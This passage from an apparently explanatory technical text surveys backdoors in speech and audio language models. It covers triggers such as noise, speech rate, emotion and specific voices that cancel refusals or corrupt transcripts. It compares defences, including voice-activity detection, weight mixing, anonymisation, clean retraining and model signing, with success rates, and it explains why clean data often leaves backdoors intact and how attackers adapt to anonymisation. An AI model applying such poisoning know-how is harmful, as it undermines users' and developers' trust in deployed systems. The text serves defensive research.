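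Lin and colleagues tried the same defence on the triggers that cancel a model's refusals. They also tried Fine-Mixing, which combines the weights of the compromised model with those of a clean one. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three audio language models.

| Trigger | No defence | Voice-activity detection | Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 89% | 1% | 31% |
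| Changed speech rate | 100% | 83% | 61% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76% | 2% |
| Accent | 51% | 42% | 34% |

Voice-activity detection almost eliminated the noise trigger without reducing correct refusals. It was much less effective against the speech-rate trigger, because it still classifies fast speech as speech. Success rates also differed widely between models, at 55% on Qwen2-Audio and 100% on MiniCPM-o.

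Some of Fine-Mixing's apparent success came from damaging the model. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-Omni refused at most 22% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, because it often gave irrelevant or made-up replies. On Qwen2-Audio, the method removed the noise and emotion triggers and left the refusals intact. On MiniCPM-o, the noise trigger still worked 93% of the time. A developer would have to test the method on each model and would also need a clean model to mix in.

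Deleting the gaps between words also can't remove a sound that overlaps the words. Yun and colleagues tried a related defence that deletes a fixed share of each recording's frames. Deleting 40% raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 11.4% to 83.2%, and the siren still caused errors in nearly every word.

If the trigger is the speaker's own voice, a defender can disguise it. Krčo and colleagues tested two anonymisation methods on backdoors tied to the voices of Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. McAdams shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps its rhythm and intonation, while ASR-BN recreates the words in a different voice. On Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, McAdams cut the backdoors' success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9%, and ASR-BN cut it to 0.6% or less.

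An attacker who expects anonymisation can add anonymised recordings of the victim to the poisoned data. This raised the success rate to 74–99% with McAdams and 53–91% with ASR-BN. These figures cover only the victims' clips, so it isn't clear whether the models recognised the victims or learned to react to anything the anonymiser produced. In the second case, anyone else who used the anonymiser would also trigger the backdoor. Anonymisation also prevents any legitimate check of who is speaking.

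### Why clean training sometimes fails

Further training on clean speech is the most promising way to remove a backdoor from a large model, but its results vary widely. Fortier and colleagues tested it on the backdoor that made a model report anger when it heard a typewriter click. In the earlier version of their study, which included this test, the poisoned encoder passed the backdoor to an otherwise clean model almost every time, compared with 63.5% of the time in the later version. The table compares their results with those of Krčo and colleagues.

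| Backdoor | Clean training data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, last 15 of 24 encoder layers retrained | Original collection | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Click, whole encoder retrained | Original collection | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Click, last 15 layers retrained | Different collection | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Watts's voice, Whisper-medium | Other people | 66.4% | 0% |
| Watts's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Other people, VoxPopuli | 50.9% | 45.7% |
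| Watts's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Other people, VoxCeleb | 50.9% | 30.2% |
| Watts's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VoxCeleb, including Watts | 50.9% | 0% |

For the click, rates below about 20% amount to removal, because a clean model also mistook 13.8% of the clips for angry ones.

The simplified word recogniser from the section on planting triggers helps to explain these differences. Its score for "stop" included a term w · s, where s was the strength of the whistle and w was the weight that poisoning had raised. Training changes w in proportion to

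∂L/∂w = (p − t) · s,

where p is the model's probability for "stop", and t is 1 if the correct label is "stop" and 0 otherwise. Clean speech contains no whistle, so s is zero and w doesn't change. A model can therefore train on many hours of clean speech and keep its backdoor.

The most direct remedy is to train on the trigger paired with the correct answer. Then s is no longer zero, p is too high, and training lowers w. This fits the last row of the table, where recordings of Watts with accurate transcripts removed the backdoor that other people's speech had only weakened. But a defender doesn't usually know whose voice or which sound to include.

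Clean training can also work indirectly, by changing the internal features that the backdoor depends on. Retraining the whole encoder changes more of these features than retraining 15 layers. The type of data also matters. When Fortier and colleagues retrained the same 15 layers on a different collection, the backdoor was removed, but accuracy on the original emotion recordings fell to 21%, compared with 69% after training on the original collection.

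Other people's voices removed the backdoor from Whisper, perhaps because they share many features with the victim's. The reason Qwen kept it is less clear. Krčo and colleagues tested only two victims in these experiments, and the results for the two differed on Qwen. VoxCeleb recordings without the victim cut Patel's rate from 41.8% to 2.8% but left Watts's at 30.2%.

The amount of training also affects whether a backdoor keeps working. Yun and colleagues' siren trigger still worked after a developer's usual training. After about 12.8 times as much training, with 80,000 larger updates on at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the siren caused errors in fewer than 20% of words. When the attackers doubled the amount of speech they used to plant the backdoor, it held up better against training on up to 60 hours of clean speech, but larger amounts still weakened it.

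A developer with plenty of transcribed speech can do this for a transcription system, but many other tasks lack enough labelled data. Avoiding such heavy training is also much of the reason to download an encoder.

### Where the model came from

Before running any of these tests, a developer can reduce the risk by controlling where the model comes from. If someone publishes an altered copy of a clean encoder, as in the siren attack, a digital signature can reveal the substitution.

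To sign a model, its maker computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters even one weight. The maker then signs the hash with a private key. A developer recomputes the hash from the downloaded file and uses the maker's public key to check that the signature matches. The developer must get that key from a reliable source, because an attacker can sign a poisoned model with their own key.

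A valid signature proves only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the maker trained the model on poisoned public recordings, or an employee planted the backdoor before release, the signature will still be valid.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a trusted supplier | Who is responsible for the model | That the supplier's data and staff were sound |
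| Signed model | That the file is the one the supplier signed | That the supplier signed a clean model |
| Known training data | What a defender should search for poison | That the search found it, or that the model came from this data alone |

A defender has the most options when the training data is known, because they can use activation clustering to look for suspect clips and retrain from scratch without them. But a list of recordings doesn't prove that the supplier used those recordings and no others. Checking this would require repeating the training, and small differences in hardware or random settings can produce different weights even when everybody is honest. A developer who trains a new model on the inspected data doesn't have to trust the old weights, but still has to trust the people who made the recordings.
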